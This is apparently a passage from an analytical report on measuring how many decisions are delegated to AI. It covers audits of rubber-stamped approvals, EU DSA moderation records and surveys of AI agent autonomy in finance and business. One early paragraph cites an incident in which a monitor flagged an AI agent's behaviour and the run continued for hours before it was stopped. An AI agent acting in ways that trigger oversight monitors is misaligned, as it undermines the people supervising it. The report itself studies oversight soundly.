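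Job descriptions aren't enough to show that staff have the power to refuse. The auditor should also find out how many refusals managers reversed and whether refusing counts against staff. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically generated debt notices for welfare recipients, employees could in theory override the system, but EDPS reports that many of them processed notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

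How quickly a refusal takes effect also matters. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

Even a small test can make the count much more precise. For the clerk who approves all 1,000 of the shop's refunds, the delegated share could be anywhere from 0% to 100% based on the log alone. Suppose the manager then plants 40 refunds with flaws that anyone who opened the file would notice, and the clerk catches two. The best estimate of *q* is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%, so the delegated share is probably between 83% and 99%.

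## How far the measured share moves with the definition

Planting flawed refunds narrowed the range for one clerk, but a company that uses AI in several ways has to settle more than whether its reviewers pay attention. Suppose a company makes 1,000 purchases in a month, worth $1,000,000 in total, and an AI agent is involved in most of them.

| Purchases | Number | Price each | Total | How the company buys them |
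|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | 600 | $100 | $60,000 | The agent buys within standing limits |
| Laptops | 300 | $800 | $240,000 | The agent proposes each order and a manager reviews it |
| Machines | 80 | $5,000 | $400,000 | An engineer chooses from the agent's shortlist |
| Vans | 20 | $15,000 | $300,000 | A manager chooses without AI |

The manager approved 294 of the 300 laptop orders as proposed and replaced the other six with a different model at the same price. A seeded-flaw test showed that the manager examines 40% of the proposals (*q* = 0.4) and catches every bad one among them (*s* = 1), so the manager examined 120 of the orders and let 180 through unread. About 5% of the agent's proposals were bad according to the approval-rate formula. That is about 15 orders, of which the manager caught six and let around nine through.

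The company could report any of these delegated shares for the month:

| What counts as delegated | By number | By money |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases nobody approved, but crediting humans with those inside standing limits | 0% | 0% |
| Unexamined approvals only | 18% | 14.4% |
| Purchases nobody approved, whatever the limits | 60% | 6% |
| Purchases nobody approved, plus unexamined approvals | 78% | 20.4% |
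| Influence weights | 88% | 45.2% |
| Any AI involvement | 98% | 70% |

The influence weights are 1 for the supplies and the unread laptop orders, and 0.5 for the examined laptop orders and the machines. By number, that gives 780 + (0.5 × 200) = 880 purchases out of 1,000. By money, it gives $204,000 + (0.5 × $496,000) = $452,000.

A range as wide as 0% to 98% is not unusual. The share in Anthropic's index of its own research is 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on the level of automation the reader requires.

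Few people would defend either end of the range. Counting any AI involvement is easy, because the company only needs to know where it uses the agent, but it treats an engineer's careful choice between several machines as the agent's decision. The 0% figure ignores how much choice the limits leave the agent. If 400 of the 600 supply purchases were repeat orders of the same paper at a contract price, a definition that took this into account would credit those 400 to the human and the other 200 to the agent. Those 200 would be 20% of the month's purchases but only 2% of the money.

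### The choices that matter most

The effect of each disagreement depends on how many purchases it concerns and how much they cost.

| Choice | Largest effect by number | Largest effect by money |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent's purchases within limits count | 60 points | 6 points |
| Whether unread approvals count | 18 points | 14.4 points |
| Weight given to the agent in examined laptop orders, from 0 to 1 | 12 points | 9.6 points |
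| Weight given to the agent's shortlist of machines, from 0 to 1 | 8 points | 40 points |

The argument about standing limits affects the delegated share by number more than all the other arguments combined, but it hardly affects the share by money. The share by money depends almost entirely on how much credit the agent gets for a shortlist, and the weight of 0.5 was a guess. Raising the weight for the examined laptops and the machines from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the delegated share from 30.3% to 60.1% by money, but only from 82% to 94% by number.

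This suggests that an auditor reporting a share of money should study the machines first, perhaps by adding some rejected models to the shortlists and seeing whether engineers choose them. For a share by number, testing how carefully the manager reads laptop orders would be more useful. Without that test, the company would know only that the manager examined at least the six orders they changed. The share that counts unread approvals as delegated could then be anywhere from 60% to 89% by number, but only from 6% to about 30% by money.

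The choice of weight also changes the ranking of the definitions. The agent's unapproved purchases make up a larger share than the unread approvals by number (60% against 18%) but a smaller share by money (6% against 14.4%), because a laptop costs eight times as much as an order of supplies.

The ranking of companies can change in the same way. Suppose a competitor also makes 1,000 purchases worth $1,000,000, and its agent buys only 50 of them without approval, at $10,000 each. Counting unapproved purchases as delegated, the competitor's share is 5% by number and 50% by money, compared with 60% and 6% for the company in the table. A report could therefore name either company as the heavier user of AI agents under the same definition of delegation.

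One large purchase can also greatly change a share by money. If the company bought a $1,000,000 warehouse that month without using AI, every share by money would halve, while the shares by number would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Under some definitions, the measured share can also fall when a company delegates more. Suppose the manager stops reviewing laptops and raises the agent's limit to $1,000, so that it buys all 300 alone. The share of purchases that nobody approved rises from 60% to 90%, and the share that includes unread approvals rises from 78% to 90%. But the share that counts only unread approvals falls from 18% to zero, because there are no longer any approvals to read. A company that reported this figure could improve it by abolishing review. A measure of rubber-stamping should therefore count unapproved actions too, at least where the limits leave the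 agent a real choice.

### Moderation decisions in the EU

Few organisations publish anything like this ledger, but social media platforms in the EU have to. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts a user's content or account must submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) reports that before the database existed, outsiders could see totals for periods of six months or more but had little information about individual decisions.

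The database is unusually well suited to measuring a delegated share, because its unit is a single action and it separates detecting content from deciding what to do about it. According to Drolsbach and Pröllochs's *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), platforms record whether they used automated means to detect the content, and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

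*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses all 630 million statements that eight very large platforms submitted in the second half of 2025, and compares them with the transparency reports those platforms published for the same period. The two sources should describe the same moderation, but they often don't match.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Automation recorded in the database | The platform's own transparency report |
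|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | A fairly similar automated share, but many more actions |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | Very high levels of solely automated moderation |
| Facebook and Instagram | 237 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | Nearly 21 million actions on X's own initiative, none of them in the database |

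Because of these differences, any combined share depends heavily on the labels that Pinterest and Meta choose. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone are about 24% of the 630 million. Adding Pinterest's partially automated decisions brings the share to 51%. If Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relabelled all of its statements as fully automated, the share would reach 89%, though Meta's reports don't support going that far.

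A combined share can also change when one platform files a larger or smaller part of the statements. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, an earlier audit, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) criticised an analysis of the database's first two months because TikTok had supplied more than 60% of its data. By late 2025, TikTok's part had fallen to 27%. Suppose TikTok had fully automated 91% of its decisions in both periods and no other platform had fully automated any. The combined share would have fallen from about 55% to 24% without any platform changing how it moderates.

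### Why the labels disagree

Meta's two accounts of its moderation have long conflicted. Tessa, Amram and colleagues' *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram had reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but hadn't marked a single action in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same mismatch after the European Commission introduced standard templates for the reports in July 2025.

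Advertisements on YouTube are the clearest case. YouTube recorded 49 million actions in the database that it took against advertisements on its own initiative, and 48 million in its transparency report. The totals are almost the same, but the proportion that involved automation differs greatly between the two sources. Missing records can't explain much of that difference, so the most likely cause is how YouTube classified the decisions.

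Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate, since the platforms supplied both. They suggest that platforms may interpret the same obligations differently, and recommend clearer definitions of "solely", "partially" and "non-automated". These terms are ambiguous when, for example, a moderator decides that one image breaks the rules and software then finds and removes 5,000 copies. A platform could call all 5,000 removals automated because nobody looked at the copies, or partially automated because a human made the original judgement. It could also treat the removals as the mechanical result of one human decision.

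Pinterest may have applied single judgements to large numbers of existing images. It filed about two statements per monthly user in the six months, more than twice as many as TikTok, and up from about half a statement per user in the database's early data. Half of its decisions concerned content more than a year old. These figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. If Pinterest did work this way, a share that counts statements would give some single judgements thousands of times the weight of others.

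X labels nearly all of its statements in the database as non-automated, yet it made almost all of these decisions on the day the content was created, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X also submits statements only about illegal content, whereas its transparency report lists 20.87 million actions it took on its own initiative under its terms of service. The database therefore holds only about 1% of the decisions X says it made. A delegated share calculated from it would be close to zero and would cover only a small, unrepresentative part of X's moderation.

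YouTube's user content has a similar gap, with 0.17 million own-initiative actions in the database and 30 million in YouTube's report. To calculate a delegated share for all eight platforms, an auditor would have to settle which count of actions to use as the denominator before deciding what counts as "automated". Monthly figures should use the date of the decision rather than the date of submission, because TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days and half of X's statements arrived more than a month after the decision.

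Even complete records would cover only decisions to restrict something. When software scans a post and leaves it up, the platform files no statement. Suppose software scans a billion posts, removes a million and sends another million to human moderators, who remove half. Software made two-thirds of the removals, but it made 99.9% of all the decisions if leaving a post up counts as one. The database could provide only the lower figure, which is the more useful one to someone whose post was removed.

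The database also reveals little about rubber-stamping, because "partially automated" could describe either a careful review or a one-second approval. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues' *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites earlier findings that platforms meet the formal requirements but omit many informative optional details. A mandatory field for the time a moderator spent would at least rule out some claims of careful review.

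### AI systems and firms in UK finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also separates degrees of autonomy, but it counts use cases rather than individual decisions. A use case is one application of AI, such as detecting fraud or answering customers' questions. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK financial regulator, 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases had some degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% had fully autonomous decision-making.

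Most of the disagreements in the purchasing ledger fall within the 53-percentage-point gap between those two figures. Part of the gap is made up of "semi-autonomous" systems, which make a range of decisions on their own but involve a human in critical or ambiguous ones. An auditor who counts unapproved actions would treat such a system's routine decisions as delegated, although the system isn't part of the 2%. The regulators put semi-autonomous systems at "24% of those", which could mean 24% of the use cases with automated decision-making (13% of all use cases) or, if the wording is loose, 24% of all use cases. The accompanying chart adds to the confusion by labelling the figures as percentages of firms.

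A share of use cases can be a very poor guide to a share of decisions. Suppose a bank has 100 AI systems. Two are fully autonomous and each decide a million card payments a month, while the other 98 each help staff with 1,000 decisions a month. Fully autonomous systems are then 2% of the use cases but make 95% of the decisions. If the two autonomous systems instead did something rare, their share of decisions could be well below 2%.

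Firms rated 62% of their use cases as low in materiality (the regulators' term for impact on the business), 22% as medium and 16% as high. The Bank of England breaks these ratings down by business area, supplier and type of model, but not by degree of autonomy, so fully autonomous systems could make up anywhere from none to an eighth of the high-materiality use cases.

Larger firms also have more influence on a share of use cases, because they have more of them. The median respondent had nine use cases and expected 21 within three years, while the median was already 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international banks. One big bank that automated its systems further could change the overall share more than several small lenders combined.

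The regulators published a newer edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It asked about AI agents in particular. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, 196 firms took part and 105 of them completed the full survey with the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105:

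- 80% used agents to support decisions.
- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

Both editions put full autonomy at 2%, but this doesn't show that it held steady, because the two figures measure different things. The 2024 figure was a share of use cases across all kinds of AI, while the 2026 figure covers only agents and is a share of firms, about two of the 105. A firm therefore counts once in 2026 whether it has one fully autonomous agent or a thousand. The regulators warn that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons between editions.

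DIGIT takes the 2% as a sign of how little financial firms let AI make and execute decisions independently. That conclusion depends on whether decisions made within predefined rules count as delegated. An agent working within such rules presumably acts without asking anyone about each action, so under the narrow rule at least 46% of the firms had delegated some decisions to agents. Attributing those decisions to the people who wrote the rules would put the figure much nearer 2%. The survey answers don't show how much discretion the rules leave to the agents.

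The more specific questions were more informative because they specified the decision, so readers needn't guess what a respondent meant by autonomy. Sixteen percent of the firms used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the next year. These answers don't measure how much trading humans control, because ordinary algorithms that nobody would call agents already execute many trades.

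### Business surveys about agents' authority

Surveys of business leaders across many industries have found much larger shares. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. Of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions.

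"Make or approve" covers two different jobs. An agent makes a decision when it chooses a new supplier, and approves one when it checks a manager's choice of supplier against company policy and signs it off. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the approving agent ratifies a decision that a human initiated. A leader whose agents only make decisions, or only approve them, would have to give the same answer as a leader whose agents do both.

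The wording also concerns permission, so an organisation that allows agents to make material decisions may have seen them make one last year or thousands, and may require a human to confirm each one before it takes effect. The shares were lower for particular powers, with agents able to initiate financial transactions at 21% of the organisations and to sign and execute contracts at 19%. A transaction that an agent initiates may still need a human's approval, as the laptop orders illustrate.

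About a third of organisations were willing to let AI agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, but only 21% had agents that could initiate transactions at all. Willingness was 54% among the 6% of organisations that had what EY considers full control over their agents, and 33% among the rest. Treating willingness as a measure of current delegation would overstate it by more than half.

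Survey answers are sensitive to wording. In EY's separate poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US companies, 91% used agents, and 85% of those said that some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. In UK finance, only 2% of firms reported broadly autonomous agents with limited real-time involvement. The companies differ in country, industry and size, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap. But a company can say yes to the US question because one agent sorts its email overnight, whereas the UK category suggests an agent with wide discretion.

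VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveyed its readers and panel members about changes to live software. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some changes based on automated tests alone, and another 24% were preparing to allow them within a year. Counting both groups gives 56%.

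The share falls again, from 32% to 27%, if the denominator includes organisations that don't deploy autonomous agents. Both figures describe the same 38 or so organisations. Of all 140 respondents, 27% already allowed unreviewed changes, 20% were preparing to, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, 16% didn't deploy autonomous agents and 2% were unsure. Those that allowed unreviewed changes did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes, so most of their software changes may still have gone through human review.

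Plumb's headline reports a fall from 75% in July to 56% in August. Because the figure includes plans, it could have fallen that far if companies abandoned their preparations, even if agents kept making as many unreviewed changes as before. The July and August respondents were also different, self-selected groups. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb checked whether this explained the fall and found an even larger drop among those decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. That makes a real change of attitude among VentureBeat's respondents more likely, though it doesn't show that businesses in general became more cautious.

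A survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million combined two definitions of delegation in a single answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that between 54% and 59% of respondents, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. Someone who attributes decisions made within human-set rules to humans would want to separate those two groups, but the combined percentage doesn't allow it.

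The results for different types of AI suggest that respondents understood the question in different ways. Conversational systems scored 59%, while robotic process automation scored 56%. Robotic process automation is software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying figures from invoices into an accounting system. One would expect nearly all of it to act within defined rules without routine review, since that is its purpose. It also has almost nothing to decide. Pogorelec points out that these answers are managers' beliefs about their own teams. Also, 37% of respondents said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, so the managers may not have known who approved what.

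In the same survey, 45% of respondents believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. This figure doesn't show how much output was rubber-stamped, because a respondent could say yes after seeing one careless employee or a whole department that had stopped reading the output.

### From organisations to decisions

Like Gartner's prediction about governments, these surveys count organisations, or the people who answer for them, so they can't give a delegated share. If 41 of 100 organisations let agents make material decisions, EY could have received the same answers in all three of the following cases. If each organisation makes 1,000 material decisions a year and agents make just one in each of the 41, the delegated share is 0.04%. If agents make all the material decisions in those 41, it is 41%. If the 41 are also large organisations that each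 make ten times as many material decisions as each of the others, it is 87%.

Even if EY had surveyed every large organisation in the world and everyone had answered honestly, 41% would still be the proportion of organisations with a certain policy. That figure is useful to a company that sells software for controlling agents, or to a regulator who wants to know how many firms to inspect. Repeating the survey can also show whether the practice has spread, provided the question and the kind of respondent stay the same.

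To measure the delegated share of one kind of decision, a surveyor would need two counts from each organisation. For purchasing, these could be the number of orders above $5,000 that it placed last month and the number of those that an agent placed without anyone approving the particular order. Many leaders couldn't answer from memory, but their purchasing software might hold both numbers. The total value of each group would also show whether the agents were placing smaller orders, such as office supplies, or larger ones, such as machines.
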